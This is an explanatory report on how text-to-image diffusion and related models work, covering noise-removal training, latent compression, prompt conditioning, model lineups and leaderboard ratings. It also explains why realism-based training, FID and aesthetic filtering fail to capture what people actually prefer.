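# Text-to-image diffusion models and why their pictures can miss what people want

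## How diffusion image models work and which ones exist

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most of the programs that popularized the technology from 2022 onward use diffusion. They start from a grid of random noise and remove the noise a little at a time until a picture is left. The best-known early examples are OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which is free to download. Use has grown enormously since then. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's image models were producing 4 billion pictures a week in November 2026.

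Many of these pictures can pass for photographs. Even so, a picture may lack the third balloon the user asked for, show a generic birthday party when the user had a particular one in mind, or have a glossy sheen that people find off-putting. These complaints have different causes, so it helps to name them separately before explaining how the models work.

### Three ways a picture can be wrong

Intent is what a particular user wants the image to show and look like, whether or not it is in the prompt. Prompt faithfulness is how well an image includes what is requested in its prompt and leaves out what is excluded. Human preference is which of two or more images people choose when asked, usually averaged over many people.

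Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop types "a red bicycle leaning against a white wall" to get a picture for a leaflet about children's bikes. The bicycle has to be a child's, but that was too obvious to her to write down. She doesn't care about the lighting, and she wrote "leaning" only because bicycles usually lean on things.

The program returns three images. The first shows a child's red bicycle on its kickstand, a foot in front of a white wall, in pleasant afternoon light. The owner is happy with it and strangers like it, but it fails on prompt faithfulness because the bicycle isn't leaning. The second shows an adult's red racing bike leaning against a white wall in the same light. It matches the prompt and strangers like it, but it fails on intent because it is useless for the leaflet. The third shows a child's red bicycle leaning against a white wall under a flat, greenish strip light.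 It matches the prompt and the owner would print it, but it fails on human preference because nearly everyone who sees it beside one of the others picks the other.

In practice, these failures usually overlap. A blue bicycle, for example, would both contradict the prompt and disappoint the owner. The terms are still worth separating because different people can judge each one. Anyone who can read the prompt can check faithfulness. Measuring preference requires a panel, and the result depends on who is on it. Only the user can judge intent, and they may not know what they want until they have seen a few pictures.

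### Learning to remove noise

Later systems adapted the method in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). Before it, diffusion models existed as a mathematical idea borrowed from the physics of systems out of equilibrium, but nobody had shown that they could make good images.

Training begins with an ordinary photograph. To a computer it is a grid of numbers, here written $x_0$, which give the brightness of each pixel in each colour on a scale from −1 to 1. The training program picks a step $t$ between 1 and 1,000 at random and mixes the photograph with noise:

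$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a grid of the same size, filled with random draws from a bell curve, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. Ho and colleagues fixed its values in advance. They divided the noise into 1,000 small doses, with the variance $\beta_t$ of each dose rising in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $(1-\beta_s)$ over all doses up to $t$. At step 100, the photograph has a weight of about 0.95 and the noise 0.32, so the picture looks grainy. At step 500, the weights are about 0.28 and 0.96, and only large shapes survive. At step 1,000, the photograph's weight is about 0.006, and the picture is practically all static. The program can use the formula to compute any step directly, without adding the doses one by one.

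A neural network, written $\epsilon_\theta$, then receives the noisy picture and the step number and outputs a guess at the noise. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the network's millions of adjustable numbers. Training changes them so as to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The training program measures the model's error by subtracting the guessed noise from the true noise at every point of the grid, squaring the differences, adding them up, and averaging over photographs, steps and draws of noise. Because the program added the noise, it always has the right answer to compare with, and this part of the process needs no human labels.

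Guessing the noise amounts to guessing the picture, because anyone who has $x_t$ and $\epsilon$ can solve the mixing formula for $x_0$. Why not do that once, starting from pure static, and stop? The trouble is that a vast number of photographs are compatible with the same static. The guess that minimises a squared error in such a case is their average, and the average of many photographs is a grey blur. So sampling, which is the name for making a new picture, goes in small steps. It starts with pure noise $x_{1000}$ and repeats

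$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

for $t$ = 1000, 999 and so on down to 1. Each pass subtracts a small share of the guessed noise, rescales the result, and adds back a little fresh noise $z$ in an amount set by $\sigma_t$. The last pass adds none. Early passes settle the large masses of light and dark. Once those exist far fewer photographs are compatible with the grid, the network's guesses sharpen, and later passes fill in edges and texture. A different starting grid gives a different picture, which explains why the same prompt never has to produce the same image twice.

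Ho and colleagues derived their training objective from a standard statistical goal, a bound on how probable the model makes the training images. The bound gives each denoising step a different weight. They dropped these weights, which made nearly clean pictures count for less in training and heavily noised ones for more. They tested the change on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, using the FID score, which compares statistics of generated images with those of real ones. The score fell from 13.51 to 3.17, where lower is better. The model's fit to the data, as measured by the bound, got very slightly worse, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per color value. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap between image quality and statistical fit to detail too fine to see, which took up most of the bits.

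### Working on a compressed picture

Modelling detail that people can't see also takes a lot of computing. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest diffusion models of the day took 150 to 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Generating 50,000 samples took about five days, or about nine seconds each, because every sample needs between 25 and 1,000 passes through the network and each pass handles every pixel.

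Rombach and colleagues' solution, which Stable Diffusion is based on, splits the work in two. First they train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that don't use text. The encoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. With a shrinking factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid, which has one sixty-fourth as many positions. An autoencoder trained only to minimise pixel differences would produce blurry images, so they added a penalty on differences that matter to perception and a separate network trained to tell rebuilt patches from real ones.

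Then they train the diffusion model on latents $z_t$ instead of pictures $x_t$, with the same squared-error loss. To make a new image, the model starts from a small grid of noise, denoises it step by step, and passes the finished latent through the decoder once. Many diffusion models can use the same autoencoder. The saving in computation let people generate images with a single good graphics card.

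The compression loses some detail, though not much at moderate settings. Rombach and colleagues compared shrinking factors from 1 (no compression) to 32 and argued for staying near the mild end, because the decoder can't restore what the encoder dropped if the compression is too strong. Small lettering and distant faces are easily damaged because they occupy only a few positions in the latent.

### How the prompt steers the picture

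The model described so far makes pictures of nothing in particular. Two additions let a prompt steer it. A text encoder, itself a neural network, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. The denoising network then takes these vectors as a further input at every step, and the loss becomes

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\rVert^2\,\right]$$

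where $y$ is the caption of the training image and $\tau(y)$ is the text encoder's output. The task is still to guess noise. Now, however, the caption carries useful information. If half the picture has vanished under static and the caption mentions a bicycle, a network that takes the caption into account can guess better than one that doesn't. What a word does to a picture therefore depends on the captions in the training data, many of which describe their images poorly.

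Rombach and colleagues feed the text in through cross-attention. At each layer of the denoising network, every position in the latent produces a query vector, and every word vector produces a key and a value. The layer computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

which means: take the product of each position's query with each word's key, divide by a constant that depends on the vector length $d$, turn the results into weights that add up to 1, and hand each position the correspondingly weighted mix of word values. A position in the middle of an emerging bicycle frame can in this way draw mostly on "red" and "bicycle", while one in the background draws on "white" and "wall". Nothing forces the weights to come out like that. The network has to pick up the habit from captioned pictures.

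Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoiser. Google's Imagen instead used an existing language model, T5, which had been trained only on text. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper on Imagen, reports that enlarging the language model improved both the look of the images and their match to the text much more than enlarging the image model did. This result was surprising at the time, and it suggests that many errors that seemed to come from image generation were caused by poor encoding of the prompt.

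Samplers also use classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference the prompt makes to each denoising step. Developers now commonly train a finished model further on people's choices between images, which is called preference fine-tuning.

### DALL-E 2's two stages

DALL-E 2 takes a detour between text and picture. It relies on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI system made of two networks, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained the pair on captioned images from the internet so that a picture and its caption end up with similar vectors, called embeddings. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, use these embeddings as a halfway house. A first model, the prior, turns the caption $y$ into a CLIP image embedding $z_i$: a plausible summary of a picture that doesn't exist yet. A second model, the decoder, draws a picture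 $x$ with that summary. Written as probabilities,

$$P(x \mid y) = P(x \mid z_i, y)\,P(z_i \mid y)$$

The prior and the decoder are both diffusion models in the final design. The prior removes noise from a vector instead of a grid of pixels. It makes two candidate embeddings and keeps the one closer to the caption's embedding. The decoder produces an image of 64 by 64 pixels. Two more diffusion models enlarge it, first to 256 and then to 1,024 pixels a side. They don't use the caption, because Ramesh and colleagues found that supplying it brought no benefit.

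To test whether the prior helps, Ramesh and colleagues trained a small version of the full system and a small decoder that works directly from the CLIP embedding of the text, without a prior. The full system scored better on FID, 7.99 against 9.16. Human raters preferred its images 57.0 percent of the time for photorealism and 53.1 percent of the time for similarity to the caption, each with a margin of error of 3.1 points. This is decent evidence that the prior improved realism but thin evidence that it helped images match their captions, since the lower end of the second range is 50 percent, which would mean no preference.

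In a further experiment, Ramesh and colleagues computed the CLIP embedding of an existing picture and had the decoder draw from it several times. The objects and style stayed the same, but the arrangement and smaller shapes varied because the embedding doesn't record them. Any such detail in a DALL-E 2 picture therefore has to come from the decoder. They also gave the decoder the caption, hoping it would capture aspects of language that CLIP misses, but found that it helped little.

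Imagen has no such middle stage and passes the language model's output directly to the image model, much as Stable Diffusion does with its own text encoder. The Imagen paper compared Imagen with DALL-E 2 on DrawBench, a set of prompts that Google's researchers wrote to be difficult. Raters preferred Imagen for both image quality and match to the text. The two systems differ in too many ways to show that the CLIP embedding caused the gap, but most later designs also pass the text encoder's output directly to the image model.

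### Straight paths, tokens and checking loops

Many newer models replace the noising schedule with something simpler. In flow matching, and in the variant called rectified flow, the training program mixes picture and noise in a straight line:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

At $t=0$ this is the picture, at $t=1$ it is pure noise, and at $t=1/2$ it is an equal mix of the two. The network learns which way to move from any point on the line. Sampling starts at the noise end and follows those directions back to a picture, usually without adding fresh noise. A straight path is easier to follow in large steps than a curved one, so sampling often needs fewer steps. *ConceptAttention* (2025) describes Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, a family of models from the German company Black Forest Labs, as rectified-flow models, but calls them diffusion models for convenience. That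 usage is common and does little harm, because training still amounts to estimating noise under a squared error and sampling still moves from noise to picture in steps.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also replaced the U-Net used in earlier models with a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. A U-Net shrinks the grid and expands it again, combining information mainly from neighbouring positions, while the transformer processes words and patches of the picture together. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, describes both changes.

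Autoregressive generation is a real departure. Here an encoder first converts pictures into sequences of tokens, which are entries from a learned vocabulary of visual fragments. A network then produces a new picture the way a chatbot produces a sentence, by predicting each token from the prompt and the tokens so far:

$$P(s_1,\dots,s_n \mid y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1},\, y)$$

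A plain autoregressive model draws an image one token at a time, with no noise to remove, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. The model keeps each token once it has drawn it, whereas a diffusion model works over the whole picture at every step and can change any part until late in the process. The autoregressive approach is attractive because one network can handle text and images in the same format, which lets it apply the language skills of a large chatbot directly to the prompt.

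NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Image is a recent example whose weights (the network's trained numbers) are published. According to the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), it has about 30 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active at a time, and a separate component of about 642 million parameters that converts between pictures and tokens. OpenAI made the same change earlier. It described the image generator it built into ChatGPT in early 2025, the first in its GPT Image line, as autoregressive, in contrast to DALL-E.

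The leading products have also added software around the image generator. ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, was OpenAI's first image model with what the company calls thinking. It can search the web, produce up to eight images from one prompt, and double-check its output, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026). NVIDIA has a similar system that is better documented. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) combines an image generator with components that write code for charts and diagrams, and with software that renders each attempt, inspects the result, chooses between candidates and repairs faults. This arrangement raised scores on two tests, GenEval2 and WISE Verified, without changing the image generator.

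Several leading commercial products are no longer plain diffusion models, and they get some things right by making several attempts and discarding some of them. The way diffusion works may therefore not explain a fault in one of these products, nor a better image model its repair.

### The models

The table lists the main lines of models. Release dates, open-weight marks and ratings come mostly from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, a ranking by public vote, as it stood in late September 2026. Each rating is for the version in brackets. "Open" means anyone can download the weights, though the licence often restricts commercial use.

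| Model | Maker | Year | Type | Weights | Elo score, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | 2022 | Diffusion in two stages | Closed | 542 |
| Imagen 1 to 4 | Google | 2022–2025 | Diffusion (first version) | Closed | 997 (4 Ultra) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL | Stability AI | 2022–2023 | Latent diffusion | Open | 455, 548, 677 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, 3.5 | Stability AI | 2024 | Flow matching | Mostly open | 839 (3.5 Large) |
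| Midjourney v6 to v7 | Midjourney | 2023–2025 | Undisclosed | Closed | 878 (v7 Alpha) |
| DALL-E 3 | OpenAI | 2023 | Diffusion | Closed | 776 |
| FLUX.1 | Black Forest Labs | 2024 | Flow matching | Open: dev, schnell | 890 (pro) |
| FLUX.2 | Black Forest Labs | 2025–2026 | Flow matching | Open: dev, klein | 1027 (flex) |
| GPT Image 1 to 2.6 | OpenAI | 2025–2026 | Autoregressive (first version) | Closed | 1195 (2.5 Sunburst) |
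| Nano Banana, Pro, 2 | Google | 2025–2026 | – | Closed | 1124 (2) |
| Seedream 3.0 to 5.5 | ByteDance | 2025–2026 | Diffusion (2025 versions) | Closed | 1079 (5.0 Pro) |
| Qwen-Image 1 to 3.0 | Alibaba | 2025–2026 | Diffusion (first version) | Some open | 1088 (3.0-Pro) |
| MAI-Image 1 to 2.6 | Microsoft | 2025–2026 | – | Closed | 1148 (2.6) |
| Ideogram 4.0 | Ideogram | 2026 | – | Open | 1011 (Quality) |
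| Nemotron-Labs-Image | NVIDIA | 2026 | Autoregressive | Open, non-commercial | – |

The "type" column deserves some caution. Midjourney has published no technical account of its models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) lists gains in portraits, product shots and lettering but doesn't explain how the model works. Nano Banana is the nickname of the image models in Google's Gemini family, and the Gemini name doesn't indicate how they generate images. A dash means that this report hasn't established the type, not necessarily that the maker keeps it secret. Ideogram 4.0 has a dash, for example, even though anyone can download its weights and inspect them. Where the column gives a type for an early version, later versions may well differ.

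New models come out so often that the top of the September table was out of date by November. OpenAI alone released GPT Image 1.5 in December 2025, Images 2.0 in April 2026, Images 2.5 in September and Images 2.6 on 4 November. Images 2.6 generates images faster, edits them more precisely and can make short animations. OpenAI offers it to developers in two variants, Flare and Sunburst.

Much recent work focuses on editing a picture over several turns. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises that the model follows editing instructions more reliably from one round to the next. ByteDance released Seedream 5.5 on 9 November, with special training to keep every pixel outside the edited region unchanged. It supports up to 100 successive edits of the same image, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节发布Seedream 5.5图像模型* (2026), which also reports ByteDance's own measurement that severely garbled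 lettering is down to 0.4 percent. Editing lets users like the shop owner add what their prompt left out. She can look at the racing bike and answer "a child's one". A wrong first picture matters less if she can correct it with little effort and the rest of the image stays the same.

Small open models have become good. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, from September 2026, has only 7 billion parameters. Martindale (2026) reports in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* that it runs on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and makes a high-quality image in under 30 seconds. It was the highest-rated open-weight model in the September ranking, with a score of 1035.

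### What the ratings mean

Artificial Analysis collects its votes blind. A visitor sees two images made from the same prompt, with the names of the models hidden, and picks one. From many such votes the service computes an Elo score for each model, a type of rating that comes from chess. Only the gap between two scores has a meaning. If one model stands higher than another by some number of points, the predicted share of votes it wins against that other model is

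$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\text{gap}/400}}$$

In late September 2026, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led the ranking with a score of 1195, while DALL-E 2 scored 542. For that 653-point gap, the formula predicts that voters would choose the newer model's picture about 98 times in 100. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came last of the 165 models listed, with a score of 455, and the formula predicts that it would beat DALL-E 2 about 38 times in 100.

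Models near the top of the ranking differ little in score. Sunburst's sibling Flare scored 6 points lower, which is well within the margin of error of about 9 points on each score and predicts 51 wins in 100 for Sunburst. Sunburst led Qwen-Image-2.1, a small open model that runs on a home computer, by 160 points, which predicts 72 wins in 100 for Sunburst and 28 for Qwen-Image-2.1.

Scores from different dates can't be compared directly. In a copy of the Artificial Analysis ranking from June 2026, GPT Image 2 scored 1339 and GPT Image 1.5 scored 1265. By September, they scored 1171 and 1105. Both had dropped by more than 150 points, but the gap between them had only narrowed from 74 points to 66, so the whole scale appears to have shifted. In September, FLUX.2 dev scored exactly 1000 with no margin of error, so the service had probably set the scale relative to that model. Ratings of new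 models can also be unreliable. HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was level with GPT Image 1.5 in June, when it had just joined the list, but 85 points below it in September.

A second ranking, run by the company Arena, works on the same principle but has its own voters and scale. On 5 June 2026, it covered 70 models and almost 5.4 million votes (Arena, 2026). A model from OpenAI led with 1385 points, and the runner-up had 1273. In the week of 23 to 29 November, Seedream 5.5 entered in eleventh place with 1296 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese news site IT之家. That score would have placed second in June. This is only a rough sign of how crowded the top has become, because Arena's scale may also have drifted since then.

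Older models have dropped in the rankings at a similar pace. When Artificial Analysis opened its ranking, the news item *Image Generators in the Arena* reported that Midjourney v6 was beating more than a dozen other models. In September 2026, Midjourney v6 ranked 115th.

*Image Generators in the Arena* describes voters as judging which images reflect the prompt, which would make the contest a measure of faithfulness. IT之家 notes that its figures record users' subjective preference, not absolute ability. The second description seems closer to the truth, because a vote doesn't record the reasons behind it. One voter may pick the picture with the right number of balloons and another the one with nicer light, and the two votes count the same. The early papers were more careful. Raters of both DALL-E 2 and Imagen judged how good a picture looked separately from whether it matched the text, and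 in the test of DALL-E 2's prior the two results were four points apart. An Elo score combines both judgments into one number. It also can't show whether a picture suits the shop owner's purpose, since a stranger who votes on her three bicycles doesn't know about the leaflet.

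## Why training for realism does not train for preference

The training described so far doesn't use the votes behind an Elo score. A diffusion model learns from captioned pictures and noise, and its loss measures only how well it guesses the noise. This teaches it to make believable pictures, which people tend to prefer, since few would choose a hand with seven fingers. But a model could be perfect at this task and still mostly make pictures that nobody would pick.

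### What a perfect learner would draw

The best guess at the noise is an average over all the captioned pictures that could have produced the noisy grid, with each kind of picture weighted by how common it is in the data. Reversing the sign of this guess and rescaling it gives the score, the direction in which pictures with that caption become more probable. A sampler that follows exact scores from static to a clean picture produces each kind of picture as often as it appears in the training data. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Stable Diffusion XL, describes this as the ideal case, in which a well-trained model's samples follow the distribution of the data.

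Suppose that 70 percent of the birthday party pictures in a training set are phone snapshots, 25 percent are adverts for cakes and balloons, and 5 percent are photographs that almost anyone would frame. Given the prompt "a birthday party", a model that has learned the data perfectly returns the three kinds in those proportions. A second model returns the fine photographs 90 percent of the time, snapshots 7 percent and adverts 3 percent. Most users would be happier with the second model, but it fits the data much worse. The usual measure of fit is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.75 and the second 2.74, so further training would push the second model back towards snapshots.

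The real data are close to this invented case. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on data from LAION-5B, a list of 5.86 billion links to web images with the descriptions web pages give them. LAION, the non-profit that compiled it, also published a subset of about 1.2 billion images that had passed a mild filter for visual appeal. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) report in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that even in this subset, 25 web domains, mainly online shops, stock-photo agencies and website hosts, supply about 36 percent of the images.

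A model also copies what its developers do to the data. Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion often drew cats with their heads cut off. Podell and colleagues trace this to the training program, which cropped pictures at random to make them all the same shape. To fix this, they gave the network each training picture's crop position as an extra input, and requested a crop position of zero when generating. They also gave it each picture's original size, which let them keep the small, blurry pictures that made up 39 percent of their data without getting blurry results. Neither change altered the loss, so the model still copies its data, but the extra inputs let the developers choose which part it copies.

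Training for realism also helps models make pictures that people like. People tend to put their better pictures online, so the web already reflects some human choice. Models also make many errors that everyone dislikes, such as melted faces, and as long as these are common, a better fit to the data produces pictures that people like better. The gap between realism and preference matters most once the pictures are believable, because nothing in the loss then favours the better of two plausible ones.

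### How FID measures realism

For years, researchers judged image models mainly by FID, short for Fréchet inception distance. A program feeds a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones, typically 50,000 each, through Inception-v3, an older network that its makers trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of a collection called ImageNet. The network turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, its features. The program then summarises each set by the average of its features, $\mu$, and by a table $\Sigma$ of how the features vary and vary together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

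$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\,\Sigma_g + \text{Tr}\,\Sigma_r - 2\,\text{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_g \Sigma_r}$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two averages. The other three together measure how much the two sets differ in spread. $\text{Tr}$ means the sum of the entries on the diagonal of a table, and the square root is the table that gives $\Sigma_g \Sigma_r$ when multiplied by itself. With a single feature of standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula shrinks to

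$$(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

An FID of zero means that the averages and spreads match exactly. Any departure from the reference photographs raises the score, even one that people would like. If every generated picture had nicer light, for example, FID would get worse.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and split the FID of 14.6 into contributions from separate directions in the space of features. One direction, which runs from cluttered scenes with many objects to clean pictures of a single subject, accounted for 24 percent of the total. The generated pictures were closer to the clean end than COCO's were. When Lee and Kim raised the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50, the pictures scored better on ImageReward, a program that predicts human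 choices, but FID got worse. Two thirds of the rise in FID came from that one direction. Much of the model's FID was therefore due to its pictures being tidier than COCO's.

FID also can't judge a single picture, and it depends on which image features Inception-v3 detects. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, a 2026 paper on combining diffusion models, reviews evidence that FID can mislead on subjects unlike those in ImageNet, such as faces. FID is no longer informative for the best generators. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) points out that they now get better FID scores than held-out real photographs do, although their pictures are still clearly distinguishable from real ones.

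### What people chose in 2023

Two human studies from 2023 did much to show how far FID can stray from human judgment. Both tested models that are now old.

In the first study, Podell and colleagues asked users to pick their favourite among pictures from four models. Stable Diffusion XL won 48.44 percent of the choices with an extra network for refining details and 36.93 percent without it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 won 7.91 percent and version 2.1 won 6.71 percent. When Podell and colleagues computed FID on 10,000 captioned COCO photographs, Stable Diffusion XL had the worst score of the three generations, although users had chosen its two versions about six times as often as the older models combined. A developer who relied on FID would have kept an older model. The company that made all four models also ran the study, but bias is unlikely to explain such a wide margin.

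The second study is larger and more careful, but it addressed a different question, whether people can tell generated pictures from real ones. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) tested 41 models, each trained on one of four collections: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, a set of faces and a set of bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers. In each trial, a participant saw one picture, either generated or taken from the training data, and judged whether it was real or fake. The more often participants were wrong, the more realistic the model was considered. This measures realism but doesn't show which pictures people prefer.

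FID was a poor measure even of realism. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four collections and did as well as their rivals on faces. But FID often gave better scores to generative adversarial networks, an older type of model in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. Outside CIFAR-10, Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between human answers and any common measure based on Inception-v3. They also mapped which parts of a picture influenced the score, and in portraits the important regions were typically outside the face.

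Stein and colleagues measured variety separately and found that it didn't account for the disagreement. It could have if the most realistic models made less varied pictures, because FID penalises low variety and a viewer of single pictures can't notice it. Replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a newer network that learned from pictures without category labels, largely removed the disagreement.

Better features fix only part of the problem. Lee and Kim repeated their analysis with DINOv2, and the largest contribution still came from the direction between clutter and simplicity. With good features, a Fréchet distance can track realism well, but it still measures the distance to a reference collection, and people don't necessarily want pictures that look like that collection.

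### Filtering the data for looks

One early fix was to train models only on attractive pictures, so that a model that reproduced its training data faithfully would make attractive pictures. LAION built the LAION-Aesthetics predictor in 2022 to select such pictures. This very small network takes only a picture's CLIP embedding, the summary vector that DALL-E 2 also uses, and estimates how people would rate the picture from 1 to 10. It doesn't receive the caption, so it can't measure how well the picture matches its description.

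The predictor learned from three collections of rated pictures, which Taylor and colleagues traced through code, documentation and an unlisted video by Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of LAION. The largest held about 60 percent of the pictures: 255,530 photographs from dpchallenge.com, an English-language contest site, with an average of 210 votes each. The second held 146,372 AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom supplied 87.4 percent of the ratings. The third held 26,730 pictures from LAION-5B, rated by 18 volunteers. Most pictures in the two smaller collections were rated by only one person. Schuhmann chose the network's design by looking at its results, and gave the collections equal weight because that suited his taste.

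The ratings don't all mean the same thing, either. Contest voters judged how well a photograph handled a theme, and entries for gloomy themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. Voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs, but Schuhmann discarded this information by training the predictor on average scores.

LAION released its filtered data at several score thresholds. About 1.2 billion pictures scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on this filtered data, and researchers have often used the smallest set to fine-tune other models. The tastes of a few hundred hobbyists and the users of a photography site therefore helped shape one of the most widely copied image models.

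Taylor and colleagues also audited which images the predictor scores highly. In LAION's data, captions mentioning women were more common above the 6.5 threshold than chance would predict, while captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. They then tested the predictor on about 81,000 paintings from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. It gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, but to only 1 of 762 by Pablo Picasso, none of the 479 by Salvador Dalí, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings.

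Taylor and colleagues then scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, mostly oil paintings and Japanese woodblock prints, and none were African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic or Egyptian works. They describe this as an imperial gaze, meaning that the predictor's scores reflect white, Western taste. Their own figures suggest that the type of object matters at least as much. Greek and Roman art, which is part of the Western canon, had the lowest median score, 4.29, and only 1 of 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects reached 6.5. The predictor seems to score flat, realistic pictures of places and people higher than photographs of objects in a display case. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the pattern, and suggest that the predictor comes closer to measuring photorealism than beauty.

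In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 100 portraits one attribute at a time and found no single feature behind the predictor's scores for faces. Blond hair raised the score most reliably (correlation 0.37), and a moustache lowered it (−0.31). Attractiveness was not among the five strongest influences on the predictor, but it was the strongest for most of the reward models that learn from people's choices between pictures.

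Both studies examine the predictor rather than the pictures that Stable Diffusion makes, so they don't show how much the filter changed those pictures. In principle, a filter can make good pictures more common in the data, but the model still reproduces the remaining kinds of pictures in proportion to how often they appear.

### Guidance: exaggerating the prompt

The other early correction leaves the data alone and changes the sampling. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to guess noise both with and without a caption. During training, the program replaces the caption with a blank at random, for example one time in ten. At each sampling step, the network then makes two guesses, and the sampler combines them:

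$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + \gamma\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\right)$$

Here $y$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ is the blank and $\gamma$ is the guidance weight. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary guess for the prompt. With a higher weight, the sampler goes further in the direction the prompt changed the guess. (Ho and Salimans count from zero, so their numbers are lower by 1.) Guidance requires a second pass through the network at every step.

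To see what this aims at, compare how common a picture is among pictures with the caption, $p(x \mid y)$, with how common it is among all pictures, $p(x)$. Combining the guesses corresponds to sampling from a tilted density, as *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) and many other papers write it:

$$\tilde p(x \mid y) \propto p(x \mid y)\left(\frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)}\right)^{\gamma-1}$$

The ratio is large when the caption is easy to guess from the picture. Guidance therefore favours unmistakable examples of what the prompt names. It makes a bicycle seen from the side in full light more likely and one half hidden behind a parked van less likely.

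A one-dimensional example shows the side effects. Let $x$ be how red a picture is. Suppose that the redness of all pictures follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 4, and that pictures captioned "a red bicycle" have mean 1 and variance 1. With a weight of 3, the tilted density is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x \mid y)^3}{p(x)^2} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{3(x-1)^2}{2} + \frac{2x^2}{8}\right)$$

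This is again a bell curve. Its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance, is the sum of the old precisions, each multiplied by the power on its density: $3 \times 1 - 2 \times \tfrac14 = 2.5$. The new variance is $1/2.5 = 0.4$. The new mean is the sum of the old means, each multiplied by its term in the precision sum, divided by the new precision: $(3 \times 1 \times 1 - 2 \times \tfrac14 \times 0)/2.5 = 1.2$.

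The guided pictures are redder on average than real pictures of red bicycles, and they vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.63 instead of 1. Measured against the real pictures, the single-feature version of FID rises from 0 to $0.2^2 + 0.37^2 \approx 0.18$, mostly because the guided pictures vary less.

### What guided samplers really produce

In practice, guided sampling only approximates the tilted density. At every step, the sampler tilts noisy versions of the two densities. To reach the tilted density, it would have to follow noisy versions of the tilted density itself, which differ because tilting before adding noise gives a different result from tilting after. *What does guidance do?* (2024) discusses this mismatch and cites a proof by Bradley and Nakkiran for a simple case with bell curves.

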